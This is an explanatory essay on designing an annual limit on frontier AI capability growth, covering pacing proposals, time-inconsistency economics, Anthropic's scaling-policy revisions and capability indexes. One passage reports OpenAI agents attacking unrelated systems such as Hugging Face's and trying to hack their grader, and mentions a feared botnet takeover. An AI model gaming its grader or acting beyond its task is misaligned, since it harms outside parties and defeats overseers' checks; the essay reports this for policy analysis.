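# Designing a credible annual limit on the growth of frontier AI capability

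## What an annual growth limit is and why it has been proposed

An annual growth limit on frontier AI is a rule that caps how much more capable the most advanced AI systems may become in a year. Many people call it a speed limit. It is one form of pacing, which means deliberately choosing how fast AI advances rather than stopping it. As of December 2026, no government or company has put such a limit into force, but the chief executives of two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have both said the industry needs some kind of pacing.

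The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, including those that a company uses only internally. A developer can use a new model well before selling it, including for research on the next one. A limit on released products alone would miss this internal use. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore covers internal models too.

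### How developers build a frontier model

Training a frontier model has two main stages. In pretraining, engineers run enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The pretraining loss is the network's average error on text held back from training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and further training makes the approaches that scored well more likely.

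Pretraining and reinforcement learning can both raise capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A rule based only on pretraining loss would have recorded almost no progress between them.

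AI now does part of the research behind both stages. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when capability advances at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on an investigation by colleagues at the evaluation group METR.

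Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems speed up the development of their more capable successors. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes the extreme case, an intelligence explosion, as a loop in which smarter AI makes itself smarter ever faster. This loop explains why someone might want to cap capability growth itself. If a regulator fixes the number of chips used for research, progress still accelerates as each chip yields more. A cap on capability growth stays equally strict however productive the research becomes, provided that someone can measure the growth and enforce the cap.

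### Halt, ceiling, waiting period, growth limit

In public debate, people conflate four policies that would have quite different effects. Suppose the best system today scores 100 on some capability index (the numbers in this example are invented).

| Policy | Example of a rule | What may happen to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | No further improvement until the authorities lift the ban | It stays at 100 |
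| Fixed ceiling | No system above 120 | It may reach 120 next month, then stops |
| Waiting period | 90 days before a new model may help build the next | It may rise by any amount, in about four rounds a year |
| Annual growth limit | No more than 10 points a year | 110 after one year, 120 after two, and onward |

The AI Futures Project proposes a halt as a stopgap, in which companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. OpenAI's proposal is closest to a ceiling. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would let those limits rise. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for its own models.

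Writers use "speed limit" in different senses, which adds to the confusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses it for a waiting period, which he lists as a separate principle from pacing, according to the outline in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, uses it for a rule that allows only so much progress at a time, which is the sense that matters here.

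Leicht also describes input limits, which restrict resources such as computing power, and safety gates, which block further development until a model passes a safety standard. An input limit can be a way to keep growth under a cap. A safety gate serves a different purpose from a growth limit, because a dangerous model could arrive slowly enough to satisfy any such limit and a harmless one could exceed it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that pace is an imperfect proxy for risk, which is what its members care about.

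### From the 2023 pause letter to the proposals of late 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay from the same period, collected the usual objections to slowing down: that it was futile, that it required persuading an absurd number of people, and that faster progress might be safer because it would be smoother.

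The next large appeal came on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society may need the option to gain time, but that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing.

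The open letter from frontier lab employees gives no rate or date. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare mechanisms but not yet to change the pace, and Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. Political pressure soon became more direct. In a letter dated 4 September on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the developers to work together to avert a catastrophe.

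Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 12 September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). It proposed three steps. First, each company would let embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Altman replied in a post that he agreed about pacing and would match the offer on evaluators (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

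By November the debate had turned to mechanisms. Leicht complained that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, and warned that politicians in a hurry would choose a blunt measure, such as shutting down one or two laboratories. On the same day, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capability research. On 30 November OpenAI published its call for limits, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation. Members of Congress already had their own bills by then.

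### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments changed his mind. One was AI's acceleration of AI research, which he dates to roughly the summer of 2026. In the other, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the grader that scored them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

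He puts the possible gain at "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A growth limit might provide that time. If the index would otherwise climb 20 points a year, a cap of 10 would make the rise from 100 to 120 take two years instead of one. If progress would otherwise have accelerated, the cap would add more time.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most general form of the argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), written in a personal capacity while he was working at Anthropic. He argues that safe development depends on safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint, meaning the ability to hold capability back when safety requires it. Safety work takes time at every stage, even when AI systems do most of it. Anyone who accepts that humanity needs a slowdown to survive in some realistic futures, but still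 rules one out, has in effect no plan for those futures. This is a strong argument for being able to slow development, but it offers much less guidance on when to do so or by how much. Carlsmith himself thinks the difficulty lies in putting restraint into practice, above all between countries.

Leicht's reasons depend less on extinction. Leicht argues that defenders need time to repair their software before openly available models catch up with the best attackers, and that legislatures need time to pass a bill within one model generation. Oversight through quarterly reports also fails if too much can go wrong between reports. Leicht adds that even technology enthusiasts might favour pacing, since runaway progress is the most likely cause of a government takeover of the industry.

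### Too little, or too much

Some critics want far more than a growth limit. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China could cover. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their own scheme, with a 15% cap starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, and they call this most likely insufficient to prevent an AI takeover.

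Other critics object to the harm a limit could do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so on his view each year of delay means more deaths, which is partly why he rejects stopping or pausing. He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads in raw capability by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. It adds that American companies could not keep a determined state from stealing their models, so a slowdown spent on security might even lengthen the lead. If this one group's estimates are roughly right, the US could keep a modest limit by itself for about a year without losing its lead, but the many years that Lifland wants would require China's agreement.

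A slowdown can also do harm. Carlsmith worries that international restraint would concentrate power over AI in a few hands. He also mentions overhang, the unused capacity for rapid progress that builds up under a limit and can be released all at once when the limit ends.

Another concern is that AI companies are themselves calling for a limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the companies may be sincere but notes that extra time would benefit them strategically. These points don't affect the argument about time, but they are good reasons for someone other than the companies to do the measuring and set the rules.

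The fear of losing the lead rests on an assumption about how rivals behave. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the common version, that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith doubts that AI fits this pattern and gives an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival rushes, your country does better to rush too, because coming first means less risk and a better world if you survive.

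If the rival holds back, however, restraint can be the better choice. If extinction counts as 0 and a world led by your own country counts as 1, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value you place on a shared order. Restraint is then better if that value exceeds about 0.56. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for a hare when they doubt one another. Carlsmith's figures are only illustrative, and a government that does not believe in the danger would rush anyway. But among governments that do believe in it, the outcome depends on what each expects the others to do.

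### A lesson in vocabulary from central banks

Central banks also deal with expectations every day, and most of the terms for discussing a growth limit come from the economics of central banking. Suppose a bank announces that it will hold inflation to 2% a year. Inflation is its target, the quantity the rule is meant to hold down. The bank cannot set prices in shops, so it sets an interest rate, which is its control (economists say "instrument"). A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so people and firms spend less, and after some delay prices rise more slowly.

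Whether this works without job losses depends on credibility, which is how far people expect the bank to keep its word when doing so becomes painful. Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year and the bank uses interest rates to pursue a 2% inflation target. Workers who expect the bank to meet that target will settle for a pay rise of about 3%, which is consistent with it. Workers who expect 5% inflation will ask for 6%, and their employers will pass the cost on. The bank must then either let inflation reach 5% or raise interest rates until people lose their jobs.

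An annual growth limit would cap yearly growth in measured AI capability, possibly by restricting the share of computing power that companies may devote to capability research. The AI Futures Project proposes that a government measure frontier capability and adjust this share accordingly. Credibility matters because companies plan around how long they expect the limit to last. A company that expects it to last has reason to move staff and chips into safety work and products, but one that expects it to collapse soon has reason to stockpile training data and prepare to speed up capability research, which makes the limit harder to keep and more dangerous to lift.

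Unlike a central bank, which sets its interest rate itself and usually gets its inflation figures from a statistics office with no stake in them, an AI authority would have to work through companies that own the chips, know their internal models best and gain by going too fast. Mistakes would also be harder to correct, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a system, while a central bank that overshoots can aim lower the next year.

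A designer of an annual growth limit has these questions to answer, roughly in this order:

1. Why will the people who promise a limit be tempted to break it later?
2. Should the measure be what AI systems can do, or something further upstream, such as training inputs, pretraining loss or the share of research that AI performs?
3. How much growth should the limit allow, and should the figure change from year to year?
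4. When the data are noisy, what counts as a breach?
5. Which controls will keep growth under the limit?
6. How can outsiders check compliance and stop companies from manipulating the measure?
7. Which emergencies justify an exception, and how can the rule survive it?
8. How does one limit apply to several companies and countries at once?
9. Who sets the limit, and what makes them keep it?

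## Why those who promise a limit are later tempted to break it

A government that announces a growth limit today will have to enforce it later, perhaps when a rival has just caught up or the economy is weak. By then, keeping the limit may no longer be the government's best choice, even if announcing it was. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It can arise even when the government made the promise sincerely, and it can undermine the promise before anyone breaks it, because people who foresee the temptation will plan for the limit to fail.

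### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) introduced the argument. One of its examples is a flood plain where society would prefer to have no houses, since protecting them is expensive. If houses do stand there, though, building dams and levees is better than letting them flood. Even if the government announces that it will never build any, buyers who think ahead know that it will protect the houses once enough people have moved in. So people build there anyway, and army engineers then build levees to protect them.

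With a patent, the government promises a reward that it will later want to withhold. Inventors spend money on research because a patent will let them charge a high price for some years. Once the invention exists, society would do better to cancel the patent and let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would not have spent the money. A growth limit involves both this kind of promise and the kind made on the flood plain, where the government has to refuse help that it will later want to give.

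Kydland and Prescott assume that the policymakers in these examples know how the economy works, agree on what they want and weigh the whole future at every step. But by the time the policymakers act, other people have already made decisions based on the policy they expected. A planner who picks the best action at each date takes those decisions as given and ignores how the expectation of that action influenced them. Kydland and Prescott conclude that policymakers should follow rules even if they are well informed and not "stupid or evil".

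The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule in this sense can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, provided that someone has specified those responses in advance. A growth limit could therefore vary from year to year and still be a rule.

### The temptation in numbers

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned the argument into a small model of a central bank. With new labels it describes a growth limit. Let g be the growth of a capability index above the safe pace, in points a year, and let e be the excess that other people expected when they made their plans. The authority tries to make this loss as small as possible:

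loss = (a/2)g² − b(g − e)

The first term is the danger from growing too fast, which rises more and more steeply with g. The second is the benefit of growing faster than people expected, worth b for each point of surprise. In the original model, g is inflation, and a surprise lowers unemployment because workers have already agreed to their wages.

Suppose a = 1, b = 8 and the safe pace is 10 points a year (all invented figures). If the authority decides afresh each year, people's expectation, e, is already fixed when it chooses. One more point of growth adds ag to the danger and brings a benefit of b, so the authority lets growth rise until the two are equal, at g = b/a = 8 points above the safe pace, or 18 in all. But people can do the same calculation, so they expect 8, and the benefit disappears because it depends on surprise. The danger remains, and the authority's loss is b²/(2a) = 32.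 If it could have bound itself to the safe pace, its loss would have been 0.

| Excess growth people expect (e) | Excess growth the authority allows (g) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (it keeps a promise that people believe) | 0 |
| 0 | 8 (it breaks a promise that people believe) | −32 |
| 8 | 8 (people expect no restraint, and see none) | 32 |
| 8 | 0 (it keeps a promise that nobody believes) | 64 |

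A negative loss is a gain, so breaking a trusted promise gives the best result in the table, which is why people hesitate to trust it. The last row shows a risk for any new authority, because restraint causes the greatest loss while nobody believes in it. For a central bank, that loss is a recession.

### How much reputation can enforce

The fear of losing credibility might take the place of a binding law. Barro and Gordon assume that people trust the authority if it met expectations last year. After a breach, people expect the worst (an excess of b/a) for one year, and then trust it again. Suppose the authority promises to hold the excess to R, and let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year's loss relative to this year's.

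Keeping the promise costs (a/2)R² this year. If the authority breaks it, its best choice is again b/a, and its loss is bR − b²/(2a). The difference between the two is what it gains by cheating:

temptation = (a/2)(b/a − R)²

It pays a year later, when its loss is (a/2)(b/a)² instead of (a/2)R²:

enforcement = d(a/2)[(b/a)² − R²]

The promise holds if enforcement is at least as large as temptation. Dividing both sides by (a/2)(b/a − R) leaves b/a − R ≤ d(b/a + R), so the tightest limit that reputation can sustain is

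R = (b/a)(1 − d)/(1 + d)

A promise of no excess always fails here, because cheating gains 32 now and loses only 32d later. For a patient authority with d = 0.9, R is 0.42, so it could sustain a limit of about 10.4 points a year, close to the safe pace of 10. For an impatient authority with d = 0.5, R is 2.67, so the limit it could sustain is about 12.7.

Those who promise a limit on AI have reason to be impatient, because politicians face elections and the AI contest may end. Suppose an authority would normally weight next year at 0.9, but sees a one-in-three chance that by then someone will have built a system so powerful that the authority's reputation no longer matters. This lowers its effective d to 0.6 and raises R to 2.

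Barro and Gordon point out that reputation cannot hold an authority to its promise if everyone knows which period is the last. In the final year the authority has no reputation left to protect, so people expect it to cheat whatever it did before. It therefore gains nothing by keeping its promise the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A growth limit with a fixed expiry date has this weakness, unless the authority has other promises to keep afterwards.

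Whether a promise holds also depends on how long people stay distrustful after a breach. If they never forgave one, even a promise of no excess would hold for any d of 0.5 or more, but if they forgave at once, reputation would enforce nothing. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to tell how long distrust will last. They add that long punishments do more harm when people can mistake bad luck for cheating. Such mistakes are likely with AI capability because measurements of it are so noisy.

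### What would a surprise buy?

A central bank gains from surprise inflation because other people have fixed wages and debts in money. Barro and Gordon calculate that one percentage point of unexpected inflation in 1981 reduced the real value of the US government's debt of about $1 trillion by about $10 billion. AI has no obvious equivalent. New medicines, tax revenue and military strength come from capability growth itself, whether or not anyone expected it. If the benefit in the model is bg instead of b(g − e), the authority still chooses b/a, but now it receives the benefit. It would therefore have announced b/a in the first place and would have no reason to break its promise.

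Exceeding the limit without warning would sometimes do harm. Companies that had scheduled software repairs around the announced pace would be exposed if attackers' tools improved sooner. A developer would gain most clearly by overtaking a rival that had slowed down because it trusted everyone else to do the same. This is a problem of races between developers.

The flood plain example fits an AI authority better. Suppose companies could build extra data centres for capability research, beyond what the limit lets them use. Using invented figures again, say the data centres cost $100 billion and would be worth $130 billion if the authority later relaxed the limit, but only $40 billion if it didn't. Relaxing the limit would also create additional risk, which society counts as a cost of $70 billion.

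Before anyone builds, the best plan is to keep the limit and not build the data centres, because building them and relaxing the limit would leave society 40 worse off (130 − 100 − 70). Once they are built, the 100 spent on them is gone whether or not the limit is relaxed. Relaxing it is now worth 60 (130 − 70) and keeping it is worth 40, so the authority relaxes it. The companies foresee this and build for a profit of 30 (130 − 100), while the public bears the risk of 70.

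Everyone in this example foresees the outcome. The authority gives way because companies have already spent their money, and it would face similar pressure over stockpiled training data or a finished model waiting for release. But data centres, unlike houses on a flood plain, can have a second use. If the extra data centres were worth 65 instead of 40 because they could serve ordinary customers, the authority would prefer to keep its limit even after they were built. Companies would then expect to lose 35 by building, so they wouldn't build. A limit is therefore easier to believe if it leaves plenty of profitable work for surplus chips. The direct remedy in Kydland and Prescott's example is a law against building houses on the flood plain, which for AI would mean restricting the construction of research capacity as well as its use.

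### Binding companies, and the second promise

A central bank, or a company that writes its own safety policy, promises to restrain itself, whereas a government that limits AI companies promises to restrain others. A company under such a limit would be tempted to exceed it even if its plans never changed, because it would keep the profit while most of the danger fell on other people. This is an ordinary enforcement problem, which calls for inspections and penalties.

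Time inconsistency returns when the authority has to impose a penalty. By the time it has confirmed a breach, the new model exists, customers may depend on it, and the company may supply the armed forces. A severe penalty does harm immediately, while its benefit, deterring the next company, comes later. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* includes prudential regulation, the supervision of banks, among its three main examples of the problem. This case closely parallels AI, because a government that has sworn never to rescue a reckless bank may still do so when the bank's collapse would bring down others. One common answer is to delegate penalties to an independent body.

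Companies also have to believe that the authority will allow faster growth later, and the patent example applies here too. Suppose the authority promises a company faster growth once it can monitor its models reliably. After the company has paid for the monitoring, the authority could keep the old limit and still have the monitoring. A company that expects this has little reason to spend the money, and more reason to hide its progress or advance its models as much as possible before the limit starts.

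A proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, contains both promises. As described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each laboratory would adopt common limits and commit not to cross one until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. This only works if the milestone is precise, because a laboratory in a hurry could declare a vague one met, and a nervous regulator could keep moving it. An annual limit has the advantage that a new allowance falls due every year. Each time the authority grants the full allowance and refuses anything more, companies gain some evidence that both promises will be kept.

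Kydland and Prescott suggest keeping rules simple, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggest that new rules might take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. Simplicity suits a growth limit, but a two-year delay is too long. Amodei hopes that pacing will gain a year or two in total, so a badly chosen limit could remain in force for the whole period.

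### The case for a simple cap

A drawback of strict rules is that they keep the authority from acting on information it cannot show to the public, such as the result of a secret test. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, asked how much freedom to give a central bank that has private information about the economy and is also tempted to create surprise inflation. They found a simple solution, which is to legislate a cap on inflation and let the bank do as it likes below it. The stronger the temptation relative to the importance of the private information, the less freedom the bank should have, and in the extreme it should have none.

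An example much simpler than their model shows why. Suppose safe growth in a given year is 4, 8 or 12 points, each equally likely, and only the authority learns which. The harm is the square of the gap between actual and safe growth, since growing too slowly also does harm. The authority always wants to allow more growth than is safe, by 3 points in one version of the example and by 6 in the other.

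| Arrangement | Average harm if it wants 3 points too many | Average harm if it wants 6 points too many |
|---|---|---|
| Complete freedom | 9.0 | 36.0 |
| Exactly 8 points every year | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Any growth up to a cap of 10 | 5.7 | 14.7 |

The cap works best when the temptation is weaker, because it prevents the worst excesses while still letting the authority choose a lower figure after an alarming test. If the temptation is stronger, a fixed number is better, because the harm from letting the authority choose outweighs the benefit of using what it knows.

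Applied to AI, this is an argument for writing a maximum into law and letting the authority set a lower limit but never a higher one. However, most of the private information about frontier models belongs to the companies, so an authority without its own evaluators inside them would know little that justified giving it any discretion. A maximum also protects only the promise to restrict growth. Companies that fear an endless freeze would want a guaranteed minimum allowance as well, and the authority could not set the limit below it.

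### Anthropic's promise to pause

No authority has yet had to keep a growth limit, but AI companies have promised restraint, and Anthropic's promise has a detailed public record. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

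Anthropic loosened its policy in stages, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it extended one trigger for a comprehensive assessment from three months of accumulated improvements to six, saying that frequent evaluations left too little time for better ones. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching it. In May 2025, the month it activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question did not depend on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. In February 2026 it released version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause.

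Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but even an extensive laboratory trial could not settle whether the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company alone could not meet the requirements planned for the higher levels, since the strongest security standard it cited was "currently not possible". The new policy adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

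Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for their safety and it cannot yet match them. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* retained an appendix of such competitor-related commitments.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders, he explains, saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build the defences the policy implied in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic, and he thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to slow down alone. He denies that the policy was ever meant to bind the company, since Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise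 it, but he accepts that the company was responsible for giving people the opposite impression.

This seems to be partly a case of time inconsistency. The promise was easy to keep in 2023, when a pause was a distant possibility, and became much harder as the thresholds came closer. METR, which developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky, warned at the outset that cautious developers might slow down while others rushed ahead, and suggested including an escape clause. Anthropic included one in a footnote, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But the company also learned things it could not have known in 2023, such as how inconclusive its tests would be, and a sensible policy should change in response to evidence like that. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed its policy because of new evidence or because the promise had become harder to keep.

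Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A growth limit would create the same incentive for any company that measured its own growth.

The damage to Anthropic's reputation is harder to judge. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the company broke its word, and that some now regard any laboratory's safety commitments as worthless. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that the company would ever pause, were rather negative at first but came to prefer an honest revision to a promise it wouldn't have kept. If other informed observers forgive as quickly, the period of distrust in Barro and Gordon's model is short, and concern for reputation does little to make a company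 keep its promise.

Reputation is an even weaker restraint when people cannot agree on what was promised. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled an earlier dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Many employees denied that it had, and the commenter remembered employees describing the scaling policy, by contrast, as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

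Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down less than seven months after the company dropped its pause commitment. This fits the company's explanation that its rivals were the obstacle to pausing. A legal limit on every developer would remove that obstacle, but the government would still have to enforce the limit later, which would mean penalising companies and leaving expensive data centres underused.

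## Measuring growth by what AI systems can do

A growth limit needs a number that goes up as AI systems get better. A single benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, can only separate models within a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's earliest language models would score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard math problems, while its later models o1 and o3 would probably get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. To compare models across a wider range, researchers mainly either combine many benchmarks into a capability index or express capability as the length of task that a model can complete.

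### How a capability index works

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. They then assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything.

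Inverting the formula gives a model's capability from its score: C − D = ln(score/(1 − score))/α. Suppose three models take a benchmark with a slope α of 1.

| Model | Score | Capability relative to the benchmark's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | −1 |
| Y | 50% | 0 |
| Z | 88% | 2 |

Y is 1 unit more capable than X, and Z is 2 units more capable than Y. With a slope of 2, these gaps would be half as large.

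Now suppose Z scores 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope. Z must be 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder than the old one. If a newer model, W, scores 50% on the harder benchmark, W is 1 unit above Z and 4 units above X. W and X can be compared, even though X was never tested on the harder benchmark, because Z was tested on both.

Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so a computer has to estimate them and the capabilities together. Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. An algorithm then adjusted them all until the predicted scores came as close as possible to 1,324 real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. These scores covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs were missing.

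The approach resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. That theory normally uses results on individual questions, whereas Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight, so whoever picks the benchmarks for a legal index also decides which skills count most.

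The data don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, because shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves every prediction the same. Epoch AI sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025, and it scores every other model relative to them. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the two models scored 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit is worth about 24 ECI points. The best models in their data improved by 0.55 original units a year, or about 13 ECI points.

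### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
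2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and falls back on expert estimates or test runs where it has no reliable ones.
3. An AI agent, meaning a model equipped with software tools, attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
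5. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours and its curve has a typical S shape. It might succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon would then be half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and an agent with that horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every such task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a task that took them two hours might take much less time for someone who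 already knew the project.

### One cap in two units

A yearly cap based on the ECI might limit the best system's gain to 10 points. One based on time horizons might limit the longest 50% time horizon to twice its length at the start of the year. Ho and colleagues provide a rough way to compare the two, having found that a model's horizon in minutes is about exp(3.69C − 4.58), with C on their original scale. Each doubling of the horizon therefore corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 ECI points.

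| Yearly cap in ECI points | Equivalent growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2 times |
| 10 | 4.7 times |
| 13 (the trend in the data of Ho and colleagues) | 7.6 times |

A limit of one doubling a year would allow only about a third of that earlier pace, which is stricter than a designer might expect.

The conversion fitted models from 2025 and earlier quite well, but extending it further is risky. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the lengths of real research tasks that models completed inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those companies' tasks are messier than METR's, so some gap was likely, but a gap this large is a good reason to write the law in whichever unit the authority will measure.

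### The missing ruler

A cap of 10 points a year assumes that a gain of 10 points means about as much at 170 as at 150. On a thermometer, the step from 20°C to 30°C is the same amount of warming as the step from 30°C to 40°C. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. Existing measures can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on choices the measure's designers made.

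For the earlier scores of 27%, 50% and 88%, the second step is twice as large as the first on the logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well, but they give different ratios for the same three scores. The second step is only 1.4 times the first on a curve that approaches 100% more quickly than it leaves 0%, and 2.7 times the first on the mirror image of that curve.

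Lewis considers this a fairly small problem for the overall trend, and worries more about how benchmarks and models develop together. Researchers design new benchmarks to tell the latest models apart, and many recent ones test math, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the latest models happen to do best. When such tests are added to an index, part of its next rise may come from the change in tests. The formula can't correct for this, because benchmarks don't all follow curves of exactly the same shape.

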